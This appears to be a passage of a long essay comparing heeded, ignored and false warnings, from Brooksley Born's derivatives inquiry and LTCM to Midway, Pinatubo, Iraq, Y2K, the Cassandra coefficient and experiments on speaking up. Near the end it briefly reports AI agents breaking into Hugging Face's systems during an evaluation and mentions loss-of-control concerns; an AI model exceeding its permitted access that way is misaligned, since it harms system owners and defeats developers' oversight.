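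Greenspan relied more on traders' competence. In July, Greenspan (1998) argued in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* that professionals had shown they could protect themselves by examining their counterparties, limiting credit and taking collateral. He expected losses to "mushroom at the next significant downturn" but saw no reason to doubt the market's underlying stability. Born reminded the same committee that on 7 May, the day of the joint statement, Greenspan had said nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested".

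European regulators shared Greenspan's faith in sophisticated traders, and Gensler (2010), a later head of the CFTC, knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly 30 years. But sophistication mainly protects a trader against bad terms. It helps less with the problem the ten banks had, which came from contracts they could not see.

The agencies were also competing for jurisdiction. In February 1998 the CFTC had objected to an SEC plan for regulating derivatives dealers, partly because it might conflict with the CFTC's exclusive authority. Born accused the other agencies of wanting to divide her powers among themselves. The joint statement said the "entire regulatory community" should handle these questions together, yet in March Rubin had declined, on the Working Group's behalf, to jointly study sales practices, and wrote that each agency would decide its own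 role. Because jurisdiction was at stake, each side could reasonably discount the other's warnings.

Pressure from the industry is well documented, but its influence is hard to measure. Rubin and Summers both cited the industry's alarm at the April meeting. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation of the 2008 crisis, that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's opposition was "insurmountable". He had reason to say this after the crisis, but the April notes give it some support, because they record him saying that he did not disagree with the substance of what Born was doing. If he meant it, he rejected her case because he gave other concerns more weight, and better evidence of danger might not have changed his decision. Rubin had spent most of his career at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and joined Citigroup after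 leaving office. Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which officials adopt the interests of the industry they oversee. The same charge is now common in disputes over AI laws.

Born also had little standing with her peers. In Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, Born recalls an early lunch at which Greenspan told her they would never agree about fraud, because he saw no need for a law against it. If her memory is accurate, Greenspan had decided what kind of regulator she was before she brought him any evidence. Her agency had regulated derivatives for decades, but it answered to Congress's agriculture committees, and the other three had far more influence over banks and markets.

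Summers told the Senate that "proponents of such regulation must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". This is an ordinary rule for proposed laws, but Born had not yet proposed one. Most traders did not have to report their over-the-counter positions to anyone, and Born was trying to collect much of the evidence Summers wanted.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Within two months of that hearing, Born had an example in Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients) whose partners included two Nobel laureates. It lost heavily after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. In her testimony of 1 October, Born cited press reports that the fund had less than $1 billion of capital left but held up to $125 billion in securities, as well as derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion (CFTC, 1998). The Federal Reserve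 Bank of New York brought LTCM's main creditors together, and they put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

LTCM's position was close to that of the dealer with ten customers. It reportedly refused to pay initial margin on its swaps, and its counterparties did not know how much it had borrowed elsewhere. William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, described what followed at a House Banking Committee hearing (*Hedge Fund Operations*, 1998). He said that in mid-September the three banks his staff helped to supervise were not preoccupied with their LTCM dealings, because they held collateral. Days later he judged that LTCM's collapse could seriously damage the American economy.

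Born called the episode a "wakeup call" and said that no federal regulator had received reports of the fund's OTC positions. The committee's chairman, James Leach, agreed that it was a wake-up call but disagreed with her on most other points. He pointed out that LTCM was registered with Born's own agency, which could have examined its books. The agency apparently had not done so even after the fund reported that it held $129 billion of investments on $4.7 billion of capital. Born answered that the annual reports did not fully reveal a fund's derivatives. That was true, but the reported borrowing was already large enough to justify an examination.

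In the same week, members of Congress attached a moratorium to a farm spending bill. The bill became law in October and barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps, with limited exceptions, until 30 March 1999.

LTCM's near-collapse changed little, partly because each side could fit it into what it already believed. Born saw hidden obligations threatening the whole system. Greenspan had predicted losses, and the creditors had absorbed them without public money. He told the committee that the chance that LTCM's failure would have caused a wider breakdown was "significantly below 50 percent", though high enough to justify the Fed's help. People could take the outcome as evidence of danger or of a safety margin, as they could with the eroded O-rings that still sealed.

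The episode also had several possible causes. LTCM had borrowed enormous sums in ordinary ways as well as through swaps, so a careful observer could blame reckless lenders or secretive hedge funds rather than derivatives. Greenspan accepted that Congress could order a large cut in borrowing across the financial system but doubted that it should, because borrowing had arguably also raised growth and living standards. He disagreed more about the economic cost of the precaution than about whether the risk existed. To those who worried about legal uncertainty, a financial crisis seemed the worst time to question whether contracts were binding. Leach said the other regulators believed Born's policy increased "the very risks" she was warning about.

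Officials had their own records to protect, too. While the Working Group was drafting its report on LTCM, Douglas Elmendorf, a White House economist, recommended stressing that financial innovation had outpaced the old rules. He was unsure how much this explained, but called it convenient because "it absolves us of regulating badly in the past". The report, published in April 1999, proposed modest reforms but not direct regulation of hedge funds.

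### From a moratorium to an exemption

Born left office in June 1999. That November, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, recommended excluding most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforced. Born's successor, William Rainer, and the other three members all supported the recommendation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Born, the member most likely to object, had already left.

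The Working Group did address one subject of the 1998 release when it recommended that Congress allow supervised clearing houses for swaps. It also considered dealers owned by insurers and other companies outside banking and securities regulation. These dealers had a small share of the market and private discipline seemed to be restraining them, so the group recommended monitoring them without passing a new law. The insurer American International Group (AIG) owned such a dealer.

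In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which broadly followed the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The Act placed most OTC derivatives outside the CFTC's authority and largely outside the SEC's. It allowed clearing but did not require it. The notional value of OTC derivatives worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

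### What the inquiry could have prevented

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split over derivatives when it reported in 2011. Its six-member majority concluded that derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The majority put most of the blame on credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. These made risky mortgage securities easier to sell, and let traders place many more bets on the same mortgages. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms owed what to whom, which made the panic worse. AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities without setting aside money to cover it, and the government committed more than $180 billion to prevent the company's collapse. Born was one of the six, so the majority's finding does not independently confirm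 her warning.

The other four members dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas pointed out that European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures, which counts against weak American regulation as the main cause. Peter Wallison blamed US housing policy. He wrote that the Commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis by tying firms together, and he treated AIG as an exception. He noted that after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, traders settled the swaps on its debt within weeks by exchanging about $5.2 billion.

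Wallison's point about Lehman is a good answer to the claim that derivatives in general brought down the financial system. But it doesn't account for AIG, a very large exception that closely resembled the example of the ten banks. If Born's inquiry could have prevented anything, it was probably what happened at AIG.

Several things would have had to go right. The CFTC would have needed to propose rules, take comments again, and defend the final version in Congress and the courts. The rules would have had to cover credit default swaps, which did not appear in any of the 75 questions and may have been outside the agency's authority. A clearing requirement would have been difficult to apply to AIG's contracts because they were custom-made. Capital or margin rules might have worked better, because AIG would have had to set money aside for each contract and would probably have sold fewer. Reports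 could have revealed the total, but somebody would still have had to read them and recognize the danger in securities with the highest credit ratings. The CFTC's handling of LTCM's filings gives little reason to think the agency would have done so.

Suppose the inquiry had an even chance of leading to final rules, those rules had an even chance of covering AIG's swaps, and rules that covered them had an even chance of being strict enough to matter. The inquiry would then have had a one-in-eight chance of limiting AIG's losses. These odds are invented, but most plausible ones lead to the same two conclusions. The first is that the claim that Born would have prevented the AIG disaster, let alone the crisis, is too strong. The second is that a one-in-eight chance of shrinking a rescue of that size justified the work involved in a great many comment letters, unless asking the questions would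 itself have done the damage that Summers feared.

Better derivatives rules would not have prevented most of the crisis. The release did not cover mortgage lending, house prices, or the short-term loans that investment banks such as Lehman depended on and suddenly could not renew.

Some of the people involved later changed their positions. Summers told the Commission that the risks could not necessarily have been foreseen years earlier, but that by 2008 the rules on derivatives were "manifestly inadequate". Bill Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them. That year Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required clearing and reporting for many swaps and created whistleblower programmes at the SEC and CFTC.

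### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a second warning in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's conference celebrated Greenspan's long chairmanship. Rajan later wrote that he had expected to show how new financial markets had made banking safer, but changed his mind when the data on banks did not support this.

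Rajan's paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, was mainly about pay. Fund managers earned a lot in good years and lost comparatively little in bad ones. This rewarded them for taking risks that paid steadily but very occasionally caused a disaster, such as selling protection against default. A manager who did this would look skilful for years. Managers who were judged against one another also had reason to make the same bets, since they were less likely to be fired for losses that everyone shared. Rajan thought these incentives might make a catastrophic meltdown more likely, though still improbable, and that banks caught up in one might stop lending to each other. He suggested making managers leave part of their pay invested for several years, so that they would share in later losses.

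Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied by defending Greenspan's view that the new markets had spread risk and made the system more resilient. Summers, by then president of Harvard, called the paper's basic premise "misguided". He compared finance to transport, where progress makes the largest accidents bigger but travel safer overall. The economist Alan Blinder was one of the few who spoke up for Rajan.

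The mechanism Rajan described was closer to what happened in 2007 and 2008 than anything in Born's 75 questions, but his was still a strategic warning, without a date or a list of firms. Born's opponents had to go to Congress to stop her from writing rules, whereas Rajan had no regulatory power, so his critics only had to disagree with him. In April 2006 his own organisation, the IMF, was still reporting that the spread of credit risk to new investors had made banks more resilient. Its internal evaluators found in 2011 that his warning had not influenced its work.

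People at Jackson Hole also had other dangers to consider. Many economists, including some at the IMF, were more worried that America's trade deficit would end in a collapse of the dollar. They too had data and a plausible mechanism, but the dollar rose as banks failed in the autumn of 2008.

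## Comparing heeded warnings, ignored warnings and false alarms

A study limited to ignored warnings that proved right would include Rajan's but omit those of the economists who expected the dollar to collapse. Few researchers have compared ignored warnings with heeded ones or with false alarms, and their methods of choosing cases differ widely.

### Remedies that cause new errors

The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that such research could produce a cure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he drew on surprises such as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and on American estimates about Vietnam. He used these cases to support an argument and did not count successes or false alarms. He concluded that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so reorganising the analysts cannot prevent surprise. He considered the usual remedies either impractical or "mixed blessings".

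Worst-case analysis would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Making officials hear every side strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones when the data are poor. Two of Betts's cases call for opposite remedies. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials went wrong partly because they followed the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, they trusted finished analysis and disregarded raw signs of an attack.

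Betts also writes that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers after he and others warned of a war in May 1973 that never came. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the officers. In October, when he was right to expect war, he could not persuade his colleagues in time.

People who dismiss every warning can be right most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war and said he was "only wrong twice". At one forecast a year, he would have been right 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

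Betts shows that remedies have drawbacks, but he didn't measure them, so a government cannot use his argument to determine whether a particular reform would do more good than harm.

### Better evidence or a better hearing?

Erik Dahl's book on surprise attack compares failures with successes. His *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets from 1987 to October 2010. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if the plotters never carried it out, or if they tried but killed none of their targets and did no significant damage. Police, intelligence agencies or other outside forces stopped 128 of the 176.

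Of the 89 domestic plots in that group, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public, and only 11 involved intercepted communications. In one case, a New Jersey shop employee copying a customer's videotape to a DVD saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles. He decided that judging the threat was "not my job" and called the police. The FBI put two informants into the men's group and arrested six men, whom prosecutors accused of planning to attack the Fort Dix army base. Dahl concludes that agencies mostly stop plots by finding out exactly what the plotters intend, and seldom by linking faint clues.

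Dahl acknowledges that he studied only failed plots. If informants had also been watching three-quarters of the cells that did carry out attacks, we could learn nothing from the figure of 66 out of 89 about what informants prevent. Some of the plots may also have been false alarms. Dahl cites a Syracuse University project which found that only about one in five people charged as international terrorists in the five years after the September 2001 attacks were convicted. CISAC's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a later project with a better design, which compares failed, foiled, completed and successful plots (121 in the United States and 314 in allied countries).

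In his book, Dahl pairs Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and then compares terrorist attacks with a plot that the authorities foiled. Jamie Sculerati, an Air Force colonel who reviewed the book, pointed out that the two comparisons differ because military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers need evidence that will stand up in court and so may set aside an ambiguous warning. Dahl could have tested this with terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*, but he did not include any.

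In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) examine what makes a warning persuasive. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They distinguish claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what the recipient could do. A report that a militia is stockpiling machetes contains none of these claims unless its author states them.

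The Rwandan genocide is the standard example of a disaster that governments allowed despite plenty of warning. Meyer and his co-authors checked the sources that other writers cite and found that most contained no actual warning (*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, 2019). Many reported worrying signs that were seen as warnings only in retrospect. This weakens the claim that governments simply lacked the will to listen, though it doesn't excuse their failure to act once the killing had begun.

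King's College London's *More About Foresight*, which summarises the project, reports that who delivered the warning mattered most. The most influential sources were senior officials who had recently visited the country and whom the recipients saw as part of their own group. Articles by established journalists in quality newspapers came next. This helps to explain why junior analysts with good evidence are ignored. But judging warnings by who delivers them is not a good way to find the truth, since someone who shares the recipient's outlook may also share the recipient's mistakes.

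The book's cases allow a comparison between warnings that persuaded people and warnings that did not. But all four conflicts took place, so the book includes no persuasive warning of a war that never happened.

### Three warnings that people heeded

Before Midway, the US Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii could read only a small part of the Japanese messages it intercepted, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025). Joseph Rochefort, who led the unit, believed Japan would attack a place its messages called "AF", which he thought was Midway. Some analysts in Washington expected an attack further north. Rochefort's unit arranged for Midway to announce by uncoded radio that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported that AF had water trouble.

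Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, sent three carriers to wait near the island, and they helped sink four Japanese carriers for the loss of one. Nimitz was more receptive than the commanders at Pearl Harbor had been, but he also had much better evidence and had seen what Japanese carriers could do, so the comparison can't show which of these led him to act on the warning. Although Rochefort had been right, the Navy denied him a medal and put him in charge of a dry dock. Laurance Safford, a founder of Navy codebreaking, later gave him the principal credit in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, written in 1944.

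In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier warned about his own building. The 59-storey Citicorp Center in Manhattan stood on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. After a student's question, LeMessurier rechecked the effect of diagonal winds and calculated that they increased the load on some joints by 160%. He had also learned that the builders had bolted these joints, although his design called for welding. Joe Morgenstern reported in *The New Yorker* in 1995 that LeMessurier estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the tower, a storm strong enough to topple it would come about once every 16 years.

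LeMessurier took this to Citicorp's executives and proposed a repair. Welders worked at night for about two months, attaching steel plates over more than 200 joints. The warning could have ended his career, so nobody had reason to suspect him of acting for personal gain, and another engineer could check his calculations. The executives did not tell the public, who learned of the danger 17 years later.

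The danger may have been smaller than he thought. In 2019, engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled the winds again and found that diagonal winds did not strain the building more than winds hitting its faces head-on. If they are right, one of the most admired heeded warnings was at least partly a false alarm. The repair was still sensible, because it cost a few million dollars and, according to the calculation available in 1978, thousands of people were at risk.

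Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Philippine and American volcanologists installed instruments, mapped the areas at risk and devised a five-level alert scale. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 within 24 hours. Many residents and officials were sceptical, so the scientists showed them a video of what eruptions do.

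The scientists monitoring Mount Pinatubo in 1991 could recommend evacuation in stages, and the evacuees could have gone home if the volcano had calmed down. The authorities first cleared people from within 10 kilometres of the summit, then widened the zone in steps to 40 kilometres as the signs grew stronger. About 15,000 people left the American air base at Clark on 10 June, five days before the main eruption. Falling roofs killed several hundred people, but the US Geological Survey and its Philippine counterpart estimate that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives.

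Only the Citicorp case had a remedy that was both clear and cheap. The evacuation around Pinatubo was a clear step and easy to reverse, though hard on the evacuees. Nimitz knew what to do, but doing it risked most of the Pacific Fleet's remaining carriers.

### Three alarms that proved wrong

After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials and experts warned of a coming "missile gap". Some intelligence estimates put the Soviet force at several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy made lower ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

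By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later put the number of operational missiles at four, against about 40 American ones. He and his colleagues had been sincere, hardworking insiders with access to secret estimates, but they all relied on the same few sources. The alarm helped justify an American build-up that sped up the arms race, though some of the build-up would probably have happened anyway.

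The swine flu alarm of 1976 began at Fort Dix, the base in Dahl's case. A soldier died in February, and tests showed a new influenza virus had spread from person to person there. Scientists thought it resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control, advised vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford agreed in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

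Vaccination began in October. Officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus never spread widely beyond Fort Dix.

Sencer's warning was credible but turned out to be a false alarm. In their official review, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%. Those odds could justify making the vaccine, since manufacturers needed months, but they gave less reason to start injecting people before anyone had seen the virus spread again. Some experts had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until then, but Ford announced production and vaccination together. The next administration replaced Sencer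 within weeks of taking office. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* says that an official who acts on a warning that doesn't come true faces a "visible, attributable price".

In October 2002, the main US intelligence estimate on Iraq stated that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" supplied much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories, so several reports that seemed to support one another depended on him alone. German intelligence controlled access to him, and he had made the story up.

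Two groups of insiders objected, and the estimate included both dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the nuclear claim. Energy Department specialists judged that aluminium tubes, which others thought were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators found none afterwards.

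Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on Iraq for the point that a wrong judgement was not necessarily unreasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, which gave grounds for suspicion. The decision to go to war is harder to defend on those grounds, because inspectors were still checking the claims. Accounts of Iraq as a false alarm also tend to overlook the ignored warning from specialists who said the tubes were for rockets.

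### The year 2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900. From the early 1990s, programmers warned that bank, power and transport systems might fail on 1 January 2000. They could explain the cause and give the exact date, and anyone could test a computer by setting its clock forward. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide, and few serious failures occurred.

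One side takes this as proof that the repairs worked. Programmers found and fixed real faults, and some of those they missed did harm. One caused an English hospital laboratory to miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, reply that countries and small firms that did very little also had almost no trouble. But Italy, for instance, used software that American suppliers had already repaired, and countries with fewer computers had less to lose.

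A cleaner test would have left a random selection of similar systems unrepaired, but no bank would have allowed that. The danger was probably real for some systems, while much of the spending on others achieved little. If so, the year 2000 problem was partly a successful warning and partly a false alarm, and people who cite it as purely one or the other are considering only some of the systems.

### The cases side by side

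In this table, independence means that the source did not stand to gain from alarm and did not merely repeat someone else's evidence.

| Case | Specificity | Could the recipient check? | Source's independence | Access to decision-maker | Cost of acting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway, 1942 | Place and date | Yes, by the water message | High | Direct | High | Heeded; attack came |
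| Citicorp, 1978 | Joints and wind strength | Yes, by recalculating | High; against own interest | Direct | Low | Heeded; danger disputed |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Place, then likely days | Yes, with instruments | High | Direct | Moderate, reversible | Heeded; eruption came |
| Siman-Tov, 1973 | Place, no date | Partly | High | Blocked | High | Ignored; attack came |
| Unit 8200, 2023 | Method, no date | Yes, against the captured plan | High | Division level only | Low for a higher alert | Ignored; attack came |
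| Challenger, 1986 | Part, date, temperature | Partly | High | Blocked | Low | Overruled; shuttle lost |
| Derivatives, 1998 | Type of contract, no date | Only by collecting data | Mixed; jurisdiction at stake | Direct | Disputed | Overruled; danger partly real |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Numbers and years | Not until satellites | Low | Direct | High | Acted on; false |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Virus and season | Yes, by watching for spread | Fairly high | Direct | Moderate | Acted on; false |
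| Iraq, 2002–03 | Types of weapon | Yes, by inspection | Low | Direct | Very high | Acted on; false |
| Year 2000 | Exact date and mechanism | Yes, by testing | Mixed; consultants gained | Direct | High | Acted on; partly false |

Access to the decision-maker comes closest to separating heeded warnings from ignored ones. All seven heeded warnings came from people who had it, compared with one of the four ignored warnings. But access does not show that a warning is true, because the people behind all three false alarms had it too. Specificity is not a reliable sign of truth either. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch named a part and a temperature, but the officials who were wrong about Iraq were specific too, naming types of weapon.

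The low cost of acting helped at Citicorp, but NASA refused a delay of about a day, and the United States went to war over Iraq at enormous expense. People's existing preferences seem to have mattered more than the expense or delay involved.

The best candidate for a difference between true and false alarms is whether the recipient finished a feasible check before making the largest commitment. Nimitz had the water message, and the authorities at Pinatubo widened the evacuation as the readings worsened. Ford did not wait to see whether the virus would spread, and the invasion of Iraq cut the inspections short. This pattern comes from famous cases, though, and choosing a few different ones could weaken it. LeMessurier's calculation passed the checks available in 1978 but may still have been wrong.

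Coding the cases after the fact is another weakness. "Part, date, temperature" seems a fair description of the Challenger warning to anyone who knows what happened, but the managers who heard it called the evidence inconclusive. A coder who thought the shuttle had landed safely might have entered "vague" instead.

Small samples also make it easy to find a factor that seems to explain every outcome. Suppose a researcher describes the three heeded and four ignored warnings in the table with 24 yes-or-no factors, each assigned at random by a coin toss. Any given factor has a 1 in 64 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in either direction. The chance that at least one of the 24 will do so is about 31%.

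### The Cassandra coefficient

The best-known scheme for judging warnings comes from *Warnings* (2017) by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, both former National Security Council officials. They studied disasters that an expert had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and looked for what the cases had in common. They named their scheme after Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. It has 24 factors in four groups, all listed in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018).

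| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | A response is available; the event has never happened before; experts wrongly agree that it won't; its scale is hard to grasp; it sounds outlandish; it is too obvious to notice |
| The decision-makers | Responsibility is spread out; the agenda is full; the subject is too complex for them; they dislike the remedy on ideological grounds; they lack courage; they settle for half-measures; they fail to see what is unusual |
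| The warner | Proven technical expert; off-putting personality; driven by data; unconventional thinker; questions received views; feels personally responsible; very anxious |
| The critics | Scientific reticence; a personal or professional stake; rejection by non-experts; a belief that "now is not the time" |

Clarke and Eddy want an analyst to weigh the factors by judgement rather than by formula, as Garber (2017) explains in a review of their book. They propose a National Warning Office in the White House to do this work.

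Many of the factors help explain why people might ignore a warning, but they do not help determine whether it is true. An off-putting person with an outlandish message and a distracted audience could be right or wrong. Clarke and Eddy drew the factors from warnings that came true, and they only briefly discuss failed warnings, such as those about the year 2000 problem and mass famine.

The reviewer at Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, applied the scheme to the Madoff case. He rated the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the scheme would have led him to give the warnings somewhat low priority, even though the fraud was real and is one of the book's examples. One reader's scores are weak evidence, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. He also objected to the chapter on a correct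 warning about Citigroup, because thousands of competent people issue such warnings about companies and he could see little difference between the correct and mistaken ones.

Even who counts as a Cassandra is open to dispute. Clarke and Eddy include Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, who in 2012 favoured arming rebels there. They argue that doing so would have stopped the rise of the Islamic State, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The Washington Times (2017) replied that the situation was much more complicated, partly because the rebels included many members of the Muslim Brotherhood.

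### Warnings whose outcome is still open

A fair test of a scheme for judging warnings would score a large set of current warnings and later compare the scores with what happened. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Dahl's conditions, the findings of Meyer and his colleagues, or the Cassandra coefficient. This kind of test is feasible, at least for routine forecasts. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with later events and found the forecasts quite accurate and, if anything, underconfident. But those analysts gave probabilities on questions whose answers could later be checked, which lone warners seldom do.

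Clarke and Eddy came closest to a test, because half their book concerns seven dangers that were still in the future: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, AI, gene editing and the networking of everyday devices. Covid-19 arrived within three years, which bore out the warnings of a pandemic but is weak evidence for the scheme. The previous century had four influenza pandemics, and that base rate alone implies about an 11% chance of one in any three years and a near certainty of one eventually.

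In 2017, Clarke told an audience that the sea might rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, according to MIT News. Even a rise of 6 metres by 2075 would require an average of about 10 centimetres a year, while satellites measure roughly half a centimetre. The rise could accelerate, but the observations so far count against this forecast.

The warner in the chapter on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that a machine able to improve itself could quickly grow beyond human control. The reviewer Bayesian Investor thought the book described his concerns fairly well but misreported expert opinion. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected such an "intelligence explosion" within 70 years, while the reviewer put the share at less than half. Overstating expert agreement matters because a listener would count that agreement as independent support for the warning.

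*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer article by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has since described how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The incident shows that advanced systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but it is still unknown whether people would lose control of a far more capable one. The coefficient gives ratings such as "low" or "high", with no probability or date that could later be checked.

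The column compares the incident with the September 2001 attacks, Challenger, the financial crisis and Fukushima, all disasters that people had warned about. Its proposal is more even-handed than these examples, because a weekly council of AI companies and security officials would write down the most dangerous plausible scenarios with the evidence for and against each. If the council also gave each scenario a probability and a deadline, and kept the scenarios that did not happen, researchers would eventually have a record of AI warnings that included false alarms.

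## Experiments on speaking up and on listening

Famous cases differ in too many ways to show what made people keep quiet or stop listening. An experimenter can change one circumstance, such as who else is in the room, and keep the rest the same. But most participants are students, and nothing terrible happens if they choose badly.

### Predicting your own courage

In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment with students at a Dutch university. An experimenter told each student about his research on sensory deprivation, which had caused panic and hallucinations in earlier participants. He then asked the student to write a message recommending the research to fellow students as "exciting" or "incredible", without mentioning the harm. The room contained a mailbox and forms for reporting unethical research to the university's ethics committee.

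Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% (14 people) reported the experimenter. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students, of whom 64.5% predicted they would report him and only 4% predicted they would write the message.

*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compares this result with others. In a 1991 experiment, a researcher asked students to fake their answers to fit his hypothesis, and 31.5% of 295 students later reported this on a questionnaire. In two games played for money, in which reporting a dishonest manager cost the employee some of their earnings, 33% and 37.5% were willing to report. In another study, which only asked people to imagine a situation, 88% were willing to report. Fischer and Gollwitzer chose these studies partly for convenience. Their explanation for the gap is that people asked about an imaginary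 case can easily tell which answer looks good and lose nothing by giving it.

The Dutch comparison was weakened by using separate samples of students for the predictions and the experiment. In the follow-up, *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo randomly assigned 600 students in Palermo to six versions of the situation. This time they measured refusal to write the message, not reporting.

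| Situation | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Told that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused a professor's request to support a false complaint | 42% |
| Also asked to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Sitting with two students who objected and refused | 76% |
| Only imagining the situation | 86% said they would |

Hearing about an earlier refusal made no statistically significant difference, but sitting beside two people who were refusing raised the odds of refusal about twelvefold. The two companions were actors who criticised the experimenter aloud, so they may have applied social pressure as well as setting an example. Some of the refusals in the table came from conformity or self-interest rather than courage. One student admitted they would have written the message if the others had not objected, and another thought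 the research was valuable and refused only to avoid the meetings.

The results suggest that an employee may gain little confidence from reading about a colleague's past protest but a lot from being able to object alongside others. When Stanley Reinartz asked for objections at the end of the Challenger teleconference, whoever answered would have had to go first.

### Facts that only one person knows

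A warning often starts with a fact that only one member of a group knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether such facts come out in discussion. Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral.

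When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose option A. In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each member read a different two, so the group as a whole still had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know different things.

Discussion often made the error worse. In one version of the divided task, support for candidate B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Members then remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known. Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and all seven had at least two members who favoured A at the start.

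Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one has only a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members think better of one another when they mention things that everyone knows. Leaders and recognised experts need this approval less and more often bring up facts the others don't know, so a junior analyst who holds the crucial fact is less likely to raise it than they would be.

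Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the basic result in 2012 by combining 65 studies. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of the facts that only some members knew made better decisions.

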